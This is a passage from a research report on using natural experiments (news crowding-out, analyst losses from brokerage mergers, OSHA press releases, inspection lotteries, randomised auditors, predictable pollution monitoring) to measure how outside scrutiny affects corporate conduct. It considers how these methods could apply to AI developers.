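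The adviser study strengthens the case that local newspapers restrain misconduct. It covers many more closures than the first study, uses different records and measures a simpler outcome, and it finds an effect in the same direction. Li and colleagues also mention a working paper on 19 closures with consistent results. But all these studies share the first one's main weakness, which is that they rely on newspapers that closed when local news was in decline. About half of the first study's closures also happened during the years the second covers, so the two are not fully independent. And a financial adviser who fears losing clients in a small town is quite unlike a company with a national market.

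### When other news crowds out a story

A second design uses big news events instead of closures. A half-hour news broadcast has room for only a few stories, so a big event can push out a story that would have run on a quieter day. If the event is unrelated to the story's subject, the loss of coverage is close to random.

*News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* (Eisensee and Strömberg, 2007) uses cases where other news displaced disaster coverage to study whether television coverage affects American aid. In May 1999, a storm in India killed 278 people on the same day that a student shot six classmates at a school near Atlanta. The American networks covered the shooting and ignored the storm, and its victims got no US government relief. About a year earlier, a similar storm had struck India when there was less other news. The networks covered it, and the US ambassador declared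 a disaster two days later, which released aid.

Eisensee and Strömberg collected data on 5,212 natural disasters from 1968 to 2002. About 10% made the evening news and about 20% received relief from the US Office of Foreign Disaster Assistance. Comparing relief for disasters that were and weren't covered would be misleading, because severe disasters attract both coverage and aid. The study therefore used two instruments for coverage: whether the Olympic Games were on, and "news pressure", the number of minutes that a typical broadcast gave to its top three stories, averaged over the 40 days after the disaster.

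An extra 2.4 minutes on the top stories cut a disaster's chance of coverage by 4 percentage points and its chance of relief by 3. If busy news affects relief only by displacing coverage, then losing a story lowers a disaster's chance of relief by 75 percentage points (3 divided by 4). The full calculation with both instruments gives 68 points, with a standard error of 25.

This large effect applies only to borderline disasters, which make the news on a quiet day but not on a busy one. A catastrophic earthquake gets aid and a minor flood gets none, whatever the networks show. Across all disasters, Eisensee and Strömberg think coverage raises the chance of relief by at most 16 percentage points. Likewise, an estimate from crowded-out news stories about companies would measure how companies respond to borderline stories, but would provide little evidence of how they respond to major scandals.

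The design also fails if big news affects the outcome in some other way. For example, officials may be following a major national story themselves and have no time for a foreign flood. Eisensee and Strömberg therefore dropped the third of observations with the highest news pressure in each year. The effect was at least as large among the rest, where news ranged from quiet to moderately busy, and it is hard to see why quiet news would in itself make officials more generous. Removing the most political Olympics, such as those of 1980 and 1984, also made little difference. However, using the Olympics alone gives an effect of 110 percentage points, which is impossible for a probability. The most likely reason is imprecision, but the Games may also have distracted officials directly.

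Crowding out has an advantage over closures for studying companies, because a busy news week is unlikely to coincide with a local slump. But it changes coverage only for days or weeks. It can show whether a company responds to a story, for example by fixing a fault that reporters have found. It is poorly suited to measuring deterrence, because a company that cannot predict the news will expect the same scrutiny as before.

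### Choosing a busy day

People, unlike storms, can often choose when to act. In *Attack when the World is not Watching?*, Durante and Zhuravskaya (2018) tested whether the two sides in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict timed their attacks to avoid American news coverage. They compared daily records of attacks from 2000 to 2011 with the evening news and a calendar of American political and sports events, such as elections and presidential inaugurations.

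Israeli forces attacked on 53.2% of the days before such events and on 38.7% of other days, according to Zhuravskaya (2017), in *Independent Media and Contemporary Military Doctrines*. The attacks around these events were also deadlier. Durante and Zhuravskaya found no such pattern in Palestinian attacks.

Several details suggest that the timing was deliberate. The pattern held for attacks with heavy weapons, which are more likely to kill civilians, but not for attacks with light weapons. It was also absent for targeted killings, which the army considers too urgent to postpone. Attacks did not increase when natural disasters, which nobody could have predicted, filled the news. Attacks were linked to the next day's news rather than the same day's, and next-day reports were more likely to show funerals and include interviews with victims' relatives. In 2002, a senior Israeli general said publicly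 that the army scheduled helicopter operations after dark to make them harder to photograph.

This kind of timing breaks the crowding-out design. Suppose a researcher tests whether press coverage makes companies fix faults by comparing faults disclosed on busy news days with those disclosed on quiet ones. If companies save their worst disclosures for busy days, the two groups differ from the start. The worst faults may also be the hardest to fix, so companies might fix fewer of the faults disclosed on busy days even if coverage had no effect.

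The timing is still evidence that the people involved care about coverage, since they would otherwise have no reason to plan around it. But it does not show that coverage reduces the conduct, because an army that moves an operation to a busier news day still carries it out, and a company that delays an embarrassing report still publishes it.

One remedy is to use only news that nobody could have predicted, such as an earthquake or a sudden death. This works for actions that take days to prepare, but others can be moved within hours. Zhuravskaya recounts that on the afternoon of 11 September 2001, Jo Moore, a British government adviser, wrote to her superiors that it was "a very good day" to release any news they hoped would go unnoticed. An AI developer could bring forward a blog post or system card just as quickly. The safest comparison therefore uses events whose dates were beyond the company's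 control or fixed before the news broke, such as a court hearing or a legal filing deadline.

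## Using losses of analyst coverage

Stock analysts watch companies more methodically than local newspapers do. An analyst usually follows several companies in one industry, forecasts their earnings and advises investors whether to buy their shares. Analysts also question managers in quarterly conference calls, and some visit factories. The analysts economists study mostly work for brokerage houses. A commercial database records their forecasts, so researchers can see when a company gains or loses an analyst.

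A single analyst can make a difference. On 31 October 2007, Meredith Whitney, then a little-known analyst, warned that Citibank might go bankrupt because of its mortgage holdings. More than twenty analysts covered the bank, but according to Hong and Kacperczyk, the others reported the bad news only after she did.

Accidents and fines reduce profits, so analysts have a reason to ask about pollution and workers' safety, even if they may not care about either for its own sake. But analysts can also do harm, because investors tend to punish a company that misses analysts' earnings forecasts, and a manager who is slightly short can make up the difference by cutting maintenance or training. Losing an analyst could therefore make a company's conduct better or worse.

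### How a merger removes an analyst

One of the fifteen mergers that Hong and Kacperczyk used was Paine Webber's purchase of Kidder Peabody at the end of 1994. General Electric wanted to sell Kidder after a scandal over its trading in government bonds, and Paine Webber wanted an investment bank with a strong research department. These reasons had no obvious connection with the companies that the two houses covered. Paine Webber covered 659 stocks and Kidder 545, and only the 234 that both covered count as treated. The two houses employed 101 analysts before the merger and 57 afterwards, and only nine of Kidder's 51 stayed.

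To find such cases, Hong and Kacperczyk started with 32,600 mergers of financial institutions. They kept the fifteen in which one brokerage bought another, the database covered both, and the two had at least two stocks in common. The six largest account for nearly nine-tenths of the treated stocks, and two of those six happened within two months of each other in late 2000. The evidence therefore comes from far fewer separate events than the 948 stocks. Still, coverage fell after all fifteen mergers and average optimism rose after twelve, so no single merger produced the result.

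For the comparison, Hong and Kacperczyk sorted the other stocks into three groups by market value, then split each group into three by the ratio of book value to market value, again by past returns, and again by the number of analysts, which gave 81 groups. They compared each treated stock with the average of its group. A stock that has done well may attract both more analysts and more optimistic forecasts, and comparing it with stocks that did equally well removes that influence. The matching was poorest for the largest companies, because few comparison stocks had as many analysts.

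Losing an analyst had a larger effect on stocks that fewer analysts covered. Optimism rose by 78 basis points for stocks with five analysts or fewer, by 17 for those with six to twenty, and by 3 for those with more than twenty, the last of which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Many journalists cover the best-known AI developers, so losing one may also have little effect on those developers.

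Later studies also use brokerages that shut down. *Analyst Coverage and Corporate Environmental Policies* (Jing, Keasey and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research which found that brokerages close mostly because of competition or regulation, regardless of what the companies they cover are doing. When a brokerage closes, every company it covered loses an analyst. Mergers need more care, because the surviving brokerage sometimes stops covering a company altogether, perhaps because the company's prospects look poor. Jing and colleagues exclude such companies.

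Closures and mergers also take months to complete, so Jing and colleagues leave out a six-month period around each one. For example, the brokerage Robertson Stephens closed in July 2002, so for a company whose financial year ends in December, they would compare 2001 with 2003.

### Accounts, emissions and injuries

If analysts restrain companies at all, the effect should show up in the accounts, which analysts read closely. In *Monitoring and Corporate Disclosure*, Irani and Oesch (2013) studied accruals, the adjustments that separate a company's reported profit from the cash it took in. For example, a company may record a sale before the customer has paid. Most accruals are routine, but managers have some discretion over them, which they can use to disguise poor results. Irani and Oesch estimated each company's normal accruals from its sales growth and its property and equipment, based on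 other companies in the same industry and year. They took a large gap between actual and normal accruals, in either direction, as a sign of poor reporting.

Irani and Oesch used thirteen mergers between 1994 and 2005, which affected 1,179 companies in their data. The treated companies lost 1.1 analysts on average, and their abnormal accruals rose by about 12% of a standard deviation, a modest deterioration in reporting. When they extended the period after the merger from one year to three, the estimate fell by about a quarter. Reporting got worse only at companies whose rules protected managers from takeovers and from their own shareholders. In an ordinary regression, by contrast, companies with more analysts had slightly worse reporting.

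Jing and colleagues used 35 brokerage closures and mergers from 1999 to 2011 to study how losing an analyst affects a company's toxic emissions. They matched each company that lost an analyst with one in the same industry of similar size, profitability and valuation. Total emissions at the companies that lost an analyst rose by 43% to 57% relative to their matches (0.36 to 0.45 in natural logarithms).

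That is a surprisingly large increase for a company losing one of about seven analysts. But it came mainly from small polluters, for which a modest amount of extra pollution is a large percentage increase. The median company released about 64,000 pounds of toxic chemicals a year, and the average company 2.26 million. A 43% rise at the median company would be about 28,000 pounds, or little more than 1% of what the average company released. The loss of analysts may therefore have changed many companies' behaviour without adding much to total pollution.

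The matching is another reason for caution. The study has 303 treated cases but only 116 different comparison companies, so each served as a match about 2.6 times on average. A few comparison companies that happened to clean up could have noticeably influenced the estimate.

Bradley, Mao and Zhang (2018), in *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?*, studied injuries using records from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the US regulator for workplace safety. The first of the paper's two kinds of evidence is an association. Across 31,336 yearly records from 2002 to 2011, workplaces had fewer injuries if more analysts covered their parent company. An increase in coverage from the 25th to the 75th percentile was associated with 1.27 fewer injuries a year per 100 full-time workers, or 16% of the average. The size of this association varied about fourfold depending on the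 statistical controls used.

The other evidence comes from eight brokerage closures and eight mergers. Bradley and colleagues compared each affected workplace with five similar ones, from three years before the event to three years after. Injuries rose by 2.7 per 100 workers relative to the comparison workplaces, or 33% of those workplaces' average. Other ways of choosing the comparison workplaces gave rises of between 21% and 44%.

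Most of the paper's other results are associations. Bradley and colleagues report that analysts matter more where unions are weak, and well-known and local analysts matter more than others. They also find that companies with more analysts invest more in safety and are more likely to tie the chief executive's pay to it. All these results have the selection problem that the brokerage shocks were supposed to solve. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* also describes its main finding as an association in its published abstract.

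The shock estimate is also twice as large as the association, even though the association is for a difference in coverage of much more than one analyst. Selection could explain this, as it did for the optimism of forecasts, but so could chance. In a small sample, only large estimates are statistically significant, so significant estimates tend to be too large.

### Studies that find the opposite

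Other researchers used the same kind of shock and concluded that analysts make companies behave worse. *Causal Effect of Analyst Following on Corporate Social Responsibility* (Adhikari, 2016) used closures and mergers and found that greater coverage made companies less socially responsible. *Do Financial Analysts Influence Employee Treatment?* (Abdulsalam, 2022), a doctoral dissertation, found that companies treated their employees significantly better after they lost an analyst through a merger. The better treatment also appeared to lead to more innovation.

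The studies may conflict partly because they measure different things. Emissions are a physical quantity, whereas ratings of social responsibility often add up yes-or-no judgements on many topics. Jing and colleagues cite a correlation of −0.17 between toxic emissions and the environmental score in KLD, a widely used ratings database. Differences in emissions therefore account for only about 3% of the variation in the score (0.17 squared), and a company could pollute more while its rating improved.

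This cannot be the whole explanation, because results conflict even when studies use the same measure. Jing and colleagues mention two studies that used KLD ratings, one of which found that analysts improve social responsibility and the other that they worsen it. Findings on innovation also conflict. Bradley and colleagues cite one paper in which analysts hold innovation back by demanding short-term results, and another in which companies with more analysts produce more patents.

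It may also matter which analyst leaves. *Female Equity Analysts and Corporate Environmental and Social Performance* examined brokerage closures and found that environmental and social scores fell significantly more at companies that lost female analysts than at those that lost male ones. Two studies of the loss of one analyst may therefore be measuring the loss of different kinds of scrutiny. If the departing analyst never asked about pollution, there is little reason to expect the company to pollute more.

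The two findings about workers could both be true. Analysts may discourage spending on pay and benefits because it immediately lowers profits, but press companies to avoid accidents because they are expensive and embarrassing. If so, we would miss these opposite effects on pay and safety by asking only whether analysts are good for employees overall.

### Monitors or a source of pressure

The best evidence that earnings forecasts can harm safety comes from outside the studies of brokerage shocks. Ozel and Caskey (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, found more injuries at companies that exactly met or just beat analysts' forecasts than at companies that missed them or beat them comfortably. The difference was about 12%, according to OHS Insider's *new study says managers may compromise safety due earnings expectations*. At the companies that met or just beat forecasts, employees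 had heavier workloads and managers had made unusual cuts in discretionary spending. This is also an association, but the pattern is hard to explain unless some managers were pushing employees harder to reach the forecast.

However, this pressure may depend little on the number of analysts. A company that goes from four analysts to three still has a forecast to meet, so the loss could weaken monitoring while leaving the pressure almost unchanged. Consistent with this, Bradley and colleagues still found fewer injuries at companies with more analysts after adjusting for whether a company had just met its forecast.

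*Analyst Coverage and Real Earnings Management* (Irani and Oesch, 2014) found signs of both monitoring and pressure. Managers who want to report higher profits can adjust the accounts or change the business, for example by postponing maintenance. After brokerage mergers, managers adjusted the accounts more and relied less on changing the business. Irani and Oesch take the second result as evidence that analysts had been pushing managers towards short-term results.

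Weaker monitoring alone could also produce this pattern. Adjusting the accounts often costs the company less than disrupting the business, but an analyst is more likely to notice it. When the analyst leaves, a manager under the same pressure as before may switch to adjusting the accounts. Losing analysts would then seem to worsen conduct if a researcher looked only at the accounts, and to improve it if the researcher looked only at business decisions.

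Several studies find larger effects at companies with few analysts. This fits both monitoring and pressure, because losing one of four analysts removes a larger share of either. The researchers tend to see it as support for monitoring, but a better test is whether the effect is smaller at companies that others watch closely, as it should be if analysts act as monitors. Irani and Oesch found this for accounting, and Jing and colleagues found that emissions rose more at companies with weak shareholder rights and less attention from environmental regulators.

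A third explanation is the cost of raising capital. Irani and Oesch cite research showing that companies pay more to raise capital after they lose an analyst. Jing and colleagues cite other research showing that companies short of money spend less on pollution control and emit more. Losing an analyst might therefore raise emissions even if nobody's fear of exposure changed, which would violate the exclusion restriction.

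Jing and colleagues found some evidence that scrutiny mattered. After companies lost coverage, analysts asked fewer environmental questions in conference calls, and the companies were less likely to link executives' pay to environmental goals. The companies also spent less on pollution control, but either less scrutiny or a shortage of money could explain that. The accounting result is harder to attribute to a shortage of money, because a company that needs investors has a reason to report more clearly. Irani and Oesch found no deterioration in reporting at companies that were issuing shares.

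Monitoring is therefore best supported as an explanation for the effects on accounting. It is also plausible for emissions and injuries, but a shortage of money might explain some of those effects. The pressure from forecasts also looks real, but losing one analyst probably doesn't relieve much of it. Some of the conflicting results may be due to chance.

### Many tests of one shock

Good natural experiments are hard to find, so researchers reuse the ones they know. From 2005 to 2007, under a pilot programme called Regulation SHO, the US Securities and Exchange Commission lifted some limits on short selling (betting that a share price will fall) for randomly chosen stocks. An economics blogger wrote about a study of this programme, then learned from a reader that more than fifty other studies had used it too (Marginal Revolution, *The Danger of Reusing Natural Experiments*, 2019).

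Even if each study is sound on its own, together they will produce false findings. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant if it would arise less than 5% of the time when there is no effect. If they test twenty outcomes that the shock did not affect, they should expect one significant result. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). Random assignment of the shock does not help, because the problem comes from the number of tests.

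The share of findings that are false depends on the share of tested outcomes that really changed. Suppose that three of the twenty outcomes really changed and that a study has a 60% chance of detecting each change. Researchers would expect 1.8 true findings and 0.85 false ones (5% of the other 17), so about a third of the significant results would be false. If they tested a hundred outcomes and still only three had changed, nearly three-quarters would be false. The *Natural Experiments* section of an online statistics guide cites simulations in which more than half of the findings were false when outcomes far outnumbered true effects.

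Heath, Ringgenberg and colleagues examined the problem in *Reusing Natural Experiments* (2022). They took published results from two heavily used cases, Regulation SHO and state laws that made hostile takeovers harder, and corrected them for the number of tests. Many results that had been significant on their own no longer were. In another version of the paper, Werner, Heath and colleagues concluded that many results in the existing literature are false positives.

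Researchers have also reused brokerage mergers and closures heavily, though neither of those cases involved brokerages. Besides the outcomes already described, they have studied credit ratings, the cost of borrowing, executive pay and acquisitions. *Financial Analyst Coverage and Corporate Environmental Disclosure* (Benlemlih, Bitar and colleagues, 2024) found that analysts improve companies' environmental disclosure. *Information Spillovers* (Belisario) found that after a stock lost coverage, its returns moved more closely with those of other companies in its industry. Researchers have therefore studied at least fifteen outcomes, not counting unpublished tests.

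### Correcting for twenty outcomes

Suppose researchers use the invented newspaper closure to study twenty outcomes at AI developers. Each result has a *p*-value, which is the chance of a result at least as strong if the closure had no effect. Five of the twenty *p*-values are below 0.05, the usual threshold for statistical significance.

| Outcome | *p*-value | Holm threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold |
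|---|---|---|---|
| Time taken to fix reported faults | 0.001 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| Days of safety testing | 0.004 | 0.0026 | 0.0050 |
| Length of system cards | 0.006 | 0.0028 | 0.0075 |
| Number of safety staff | 0.020 | 0.0029 | 0.0100 |
| Number of outside evaluations | 0.040 | 0.0031 | 0.0125 |

Holm's method limits the chance of any false finding to 5%. The researcher ranks the *p*-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05 ÷ 20, the second with 0.05 ÷ 19, and so on, stopping at the first one above its threshold. Here only the time taken to fix faults passes, because the second *p*-value, 0.004, is above its threshold of 0.0026.

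The Benjamini–Hochberg method is more lenient. It allows some false findings but limits their expected share of all accepted findings to 5%. Each result's threshold is its rank multiplied by 0.05 ÷ 20, so the third result has to be below 0.0075. The researcher accepts the last result that meets its threshold and every result ranked above it, which makes three in this example. The method suits a researcher choosing which effects to investigate further, but a regulator about to rely on a single finding might prefer Holm's stronger guarantee.

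The standard Benjamini–Hochberg method assumes that the tests are independent or tend to err in the same direction. Holm's method works however the tests are related, but it can be too strict when outcomes move together, as safety staff and days of testing might. An early version of *Reusing Natural Experiments* (2019) therefore proposes corrections that account for dependence between tests. One such correction involves picking the "treated" companies at random many times and recording the strongest of the twenty results each time. A real result then has to be stronger than the strongest result in 95% of these random draws.

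All these corrections work only if every test is counted. If the fifteen failed tests went unreported, a reader would see only five results and correct for five, and all five would then pass under both methods. AI developers will probably provide only a few usable shocks, so many researchers may end up studying the same ones. They could keep a public list where everyone enters each outcome before looking at the data, which would show how many tests to correct for.

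A rough version of this correction can be applied to the brokerage studies. In a single test, an estimate must be at least 1.96 times its standard error to be significant at the 5% level. With twenty outcomes, Holm's first threshold raises that ratio to about 3.02. The estimates for the loss of coverage itself exceed this, with ratios of 5.7 in Hong and Kacperczyk's study and 3.7 in Irani and Oesch's first paper. Jing and colleagues' six main estimates for emissions have ratios between 2.60 and 2.92. Under Holm's method, they would pass only if several other outcomes had passed first. Under Benjamini–Hochberg, the strongest of them would pass if one other outcome had a smaller *p*-value.

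This makes the emissions result weaker than it looks in isolation, but doesn't show that it is false. Agreement among the brokerage studies is less reassuring than it might seem, because they use many of the same mergers and often the same companies. Heese and colleagues found a borderline rise in toxic emissions after newspaper closures. Because those closures have nothing to do with brokerages, this finding adds more support than another outcome tested on the same mergers would.

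## Using changes in inspection and official publicity

Government inspectors, unlike journalists and analysts, can enter a workplace and fine its owner. Their agency can also publicise what they found. An ordinary inspection combines the visit, the fine and the publicity, so even a good estimate of its effect would not show which of these companies respond to. Researchers have therefore looked for settings in which only some of them varied.

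### Press releases about large fines

In 2009 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) told its regional offices to issue a press release about any inspection that led to a fine of at least $40,000, or $45,000 in three of its ten regions. Only about 1% of inspections led to fines that large. The releases went to local newspapers and trade publications, and the head of OSHA called the policy "regulation by shaming".

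The companies that OSHA shamed had worse safety records than others, so a simple comparison would be misleading. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) uses regression discontinuity, comparing cases with fines just above the $40,000 cutoff for press releases to cases with fines just below it. A workplace fined $41,000 is probably no more dangerous than one fined $39,000, because inspectors differ in strictness and do not check every rule on every visit, but it is much more likely to get a press release. Johnson fits one line to the outcomes below the cutoff and another to those above it, then measures the gap between the lines at the cutoff. The slopes account for the tendency of larger fines to go with worse safety, so a sudden jump at $40,000 is hard to explain except by the publicity.

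The method fails if companies or inspectors can choose which side of the cutoff a fine lands on. A company that knew about the cutoff would try hard to get a $41,000 fine down to $39,000. But OSHA told only its own staff about it, and in a 2017 draft Johnson found no unusual cluster of fines on either side. Two regions had already used the $40,000 cutoff for years before 2009. Crossing it had a similar effect in those regions during that earlier period, and had no effect in the other regions until OSHA adopted the policy there.

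Johnson looked mainly at other workplaces in the same sector within 5 kilometres of the one OSHA had fined. Over the next three years, inspectors found 0.40 fewer violations per inspection at these neighbours, against an average of 2.3, if the original fine was just above the cutoff rather than just below it. OSHA's offices did not follow the rule strictly, so crossing the cutoff raised the chance of a press release by only 24 percentage points. Dividing 0.40 by 0.24 gives the estimated effect of an actual press release, which is about 1.7 fewer violations per inspection, a fall of 73%.

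That figure is imprecise. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.4 to 2.9 fewer violations, and the upper end exceeds the average number of violations per workplace. The estimate falls to 0.66 when the area extends to 50 kilometres, though it remains statistically significant. Johnson's abstract equates one press release with 210 inspections, whereas the draft put the number at 40 or more, counting only workplaces within 5 kilometres. The evidence that publicity reduced violations is therefore much stronger than the evidence for the size of the reduction.

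Inspectors see violations only at the workplaces they visit, and they often visit because of an accident or complaint. If publicity makes the most dangerous workplaces safer, fewer of them will have accidents and attract inspectors, so the inspected workplaces will no longer be comparable. Johnson shows in an appendix that this can distort the results even if press releases are random. One remedy is to use only inspections that OSHA planned in advance. For these, crossing the cutoff changed log penalties by −0.11, which was only borderline significant, compared with −0.14 for all inspections.

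The improvement seems to have depended on workers. In areas where unions were common, crossing the cutoff reduced neighbours' violations by 0.46, and where unions were rare it had no effect. Johnson argues that workers who read about hazards can demand changes only if they have bargaining power. Part of the effect may also have come from managers learning from the press releases which rules OSHA was enforcing. Johnson doubts this, because violations of the rules named in a release fell by the same number as violations of other rules. But the named rules had fewer violations to begin with, so violations fell by 25% for them and 15% for the rest.

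The evidence that the shamed workplaces themselves improved is weaker. They had 1.4 fewer violations at later inspections of all kinds, but the estimate shrinks to 0.64 (standard error 0.74) when Johnson leaves out inspections that followed accidents, complaints or referrals. If Johnson had used the neighbours as the comparison group, some or all of the effect would have been hidden, because the publicity affected them too.

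Governments can also stop this kind of publicity. ENR, a construction trade magazine, reported that OSHA announced no enforcement actions against construction companies in the first months after Donald Trump took office in 2017. Humber (2025) noted in *When OSHA stops talking, workers pay the price* that OSHA's press releases stopped altogether in January 2025. Enforcement announcements had resumed by February 2026, according to OSHA's *News Releases*. No company's conduct caused these halts, so they look like useful coverage shocks, and companies in the 21 states that run their own safety agencies could serve as a comparison group. However, a new administration may also change how strictly OSHA inspects, and a researcher would have to separate the effect of that change from the effect of lost publicity.

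### Inspections by lottery

From 1996 to 2006, California's workplace safety agency randomly chose some companies in dangerous industries to inspect. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these companies with 409 similar ones that the agency had not chosen. Inspections reduced injuries by 9.4% and the cost of injuries by 26%. The improvement lasted at least five years, and the researchers found no sign that inspections hurt sales, employment or company survival.

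Levine and colleagues measured injuries by counting workers' compensation claims, because an inspection does not change a company's incentives for recording those. An inspection can change the injury log that a company has to keep. Inspectors often find the log incomplete and order the company to improve it, so recorded injuries can rise while actual injuries fall. In testimony to Congress, Levine (2012) gave an example of this detection effect from the late 1980s. When OSHA fined a few large plants millions of dollars for poor records, the injury rates reported by very large manufacturing plants more than doubled.

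Although the agency chose companies at random, the study was not a true randomised trial. The researchers did not have the list the agency had drawn from, so they had to find matches themselves. Some of the matches may have been companies that the agency had picked but inspectors had skipped. A review by the US Department of Labor rated the evidence as moderate for this reason, but noted that the two groups had similar injury trends before the inspections.

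The same researchers later studied a federal programme for which they did know who had entered the lottery, covering 13,251 workplaces between 2001 and 2010. *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, a summary by the study's funder, Arnold Ventures, reports that being chosen in the lottery reduced serious injuries by 3%. Only about 80% of the chosen workplaces were inspected, so an inspection itself reduced serious injuries by about 4%. The result narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.07).

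The 4% figure is probably too low, because OSHA also inspected 24% of the other workplaces within the next three years, which made the two groups more alike. The published version, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), reports that each inspection reduced serious injuries by 9% over five years. Adjusting for the later inspections probably accounts for some of the difference. The 3% estimate has the advantage that the researchers specified the analysis in advance. Together, the two studies suggest that inspections prevent some injuries, but probably no more than about one in ten.

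This is much less than the 73% fall in violations after a press release, but the two figures measure different things. *Regulation by shaming* (American Economic Association, 2020) reports that other research has found that an inspection reduces later violations by 48%. If so, a company can remove nearly half its violations and still have more than 90% of its injuries. Johnson's draft reports that serious accidents fell by 47% near workplaces with fines just above the cutoff, but the true effect on accidents is probably much smaller. Crossing the cutoff made a press release only about 25 percentage points more likely, so each release would have had to prevent more accidents than the average area had.

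The lottery studies also don't measure how much the threat of inspection deters, because the workplaces that weren't picked had faced the same threat as those that were. The studies measure only the effect of the visit and what follows from it, such as a repair that the inspector ordered. If fear of a visit keeps all workplaces careful, an inspection system might prevent many more injuries than these estimates imply.

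### Auditors whom the plant does not choose

OSHA's inspectors work for the government, but AI developers mostly decide which evaluators to let in. Plants in the Indian state of Gujarat had similar control over who audited their pollution. Since 1996, the state has required plants with high pollution potential to hire a private auditor, who measures their emissions three times a year and reports to the regulator. As safeguards, an auditor could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row and could lose certification for false reports.

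*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with 473 plants. Half kept the old system. The other half got randomly assigned auditors, who received a flat fee from a central fund. Engineers from an independent agency repeated a random 20% of these auditors' measurements, without warning the plants. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy.

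Under the old system, auditors often reported false readings. In 29% of cases, they reported a reading below the legal limit when the true level was above it. For particulates, they reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit, while the true share was 59%, according to a research summary by Duflo and colleagues. Many of the false readings were just under the limit. Plants often paid less for an audit than the measurements would have cost, so some auditors probably never took the measurements.

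Under the new system, false passes fell by 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully on plants in the new one, so the improvement came from their changed incentives and not from a change in who did the work. The plants also cut their pollution. About six months after the last audit, a separate survey found that it was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties.

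Someone who saw only the audit reports might have missed all this. Auditors under the new system reported readings 0.15 to 0.21 standard deviations higher, relative to true pollution levels, than auditors under the old one. True pollution fell by about the same amount, so the two changes could have cancelled out in the reports.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from random assignment, central payment, repeat measurements or pay for accuracy. This matters to anyone who wants to copy only part of it. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* suggests that assignment alone may not be enough. It studied Chinese cities where outside companies ran pollution monitors but had not chosen which cities they worked in. The study reports that some cities gave other contracts to the company running their monitors, and that measured pollution dropped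 around the time they signed those contracts.

### Air quality on unmonitored days

Even an accurate monitor can give misleading results if polluters know when it will run. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) lets many monitoring sites measure airborne particles on only one day in six, which costs about half as much as daily monitoring. The EPA publishes the dates a year ahead. In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) used satellite data to measure the air at 1,193 of these sites on both monitored and unmonitored days.

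From 2001 to 2013, particle pollution was 1.6% lower on monitored days than on unmonitored ones. Weather and the working week do not follow the six-day monitoring cycle, so neither plausibly explains the gap. Zou found no gap at sites that measured the air every day, or around monitors for pollutants that had no legal limit. The gap also disappeared after monitoring sites closed. The gap was more than 7% when a county's pollution in the previous month had been above the annual limit, and almost zero when the air had been clean.

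The limits apply to whole counties, and a county that breaks them can lose federal highway money, so local governments have a reason to help. When they expect bad air, many issue warnings that ask residents to drive less and save energy. Zou found that these warnings were 10% more likely on monitored days. The increase accounts for only about 100 of the 6,232 warnings in the data, so local governments may also have reduced pollution in other ways, or factories may have acted on their own.

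After a monitoring site closed, pollution rose on the days when it would have been measured and barely changed on other days. The monitor had therefore improved the air on only one day in six, which lowers average pollution by less than 0.3%. Its readings were also about 1.3% below the true average. The monitoring schedule thus made the air look cleaner with almost no real improvement. This estimate doesn't cover the air pollution laws as a whole, which may have reduced pollution every day.

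More frequent monitoring may solve much of the problem. At sites that measured the air every third day, the gap was under 0.3% and statistically indistinguishable from zero. The EPA Office of Inspector General (2025) has since examined whether intermittent monitoring leads to underreported pollution. A less predictable schedule would also help, as long as those being monitored do not control the monitor. *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou) presents a way to detect local governments that switch monitors off when they expect bad air. AI evaluations that always happen shortly before a release are also predictable, so a developer could prepare for them without being as careful at other times.

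### Secret inquiries

Most formal inquiries have no lottery, cutoff or calendar that a researcher could use. A regulator opens one because it suspects wrongdoing, as Ofcom did with X, and often tells only the company. At the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), only the staff, the company's senior managers and its outside lawyers know about an active investigation. The company does not have to disclose it, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Insider Trading and Undisclosed SEC Probes* (2020). The clothing company Under Armour confirmed that it was under investigation only after the Wall Street Journal reported it in November 2019, according to The Dig's *New Research on Undisclosed SEC Investigations*.

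In *Undisclosed SEC Investigations*, Blackburne, Kepler and colleagues (2021) examined nearly 13,000 investigations using records the SEC had released. Most corporate investigations unfold in secret, according to the Foster School of Business. In the undisclosed cases that ended worst for the company, insiders sold unusually large amounts of stock, and their trades earned abnormally high returns.

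Managers evidently took these investigations seriously long before the public heard of them. If a company starts to behave better when a secret inquiry opens, a researcher who compares its conduct before and after the public announcement will count part of the improvement as the company's normal behaviour and so underestimate the inquiry's effect.

Published cases are also a selected sample. *The road not taken* describes how one SEC division checks companies' filings for signs of misreporting and refers suspicious cases to a second division. The second division investigates these referrals, along with whistleblower tips and its own leads. The SEC's published enforcement releases show only the combined result of the two divisions' choices.

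An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose 200 companies each have a fault, and a regulator opens inquiries into 100 of them, chosen at random to set aside the problem that real inquiries follow suspicion. An inquiry doubles the chance that a company fixes its fault, from 30% to 60%. The regulator announces half of the inquiries in which the company does not fix the fault, but only a tenth of those in which it does.

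| | Companies | Fixed the fault | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inquiry, announced | 26 | 6 | 23% |
| Inquiry, kept secret | 74 | 54 | 73% |
| No inquiry | 100 | 30 | 30% |

A researcher who relies on announcements would compare the 26 companies in the first row with the other 174, of which 84, or 48%, fixed the fault. Inquiries would appear to lower the chance of a repair by 25 percentage points, when they actually raise it by 30. This error arises because the announced cases involve the stubborn companies, and the comparison group includes 74 companies that were also under investigation. If regulators preferred to announce their successes, the comparison would overstate the benefit of inquiries instead.

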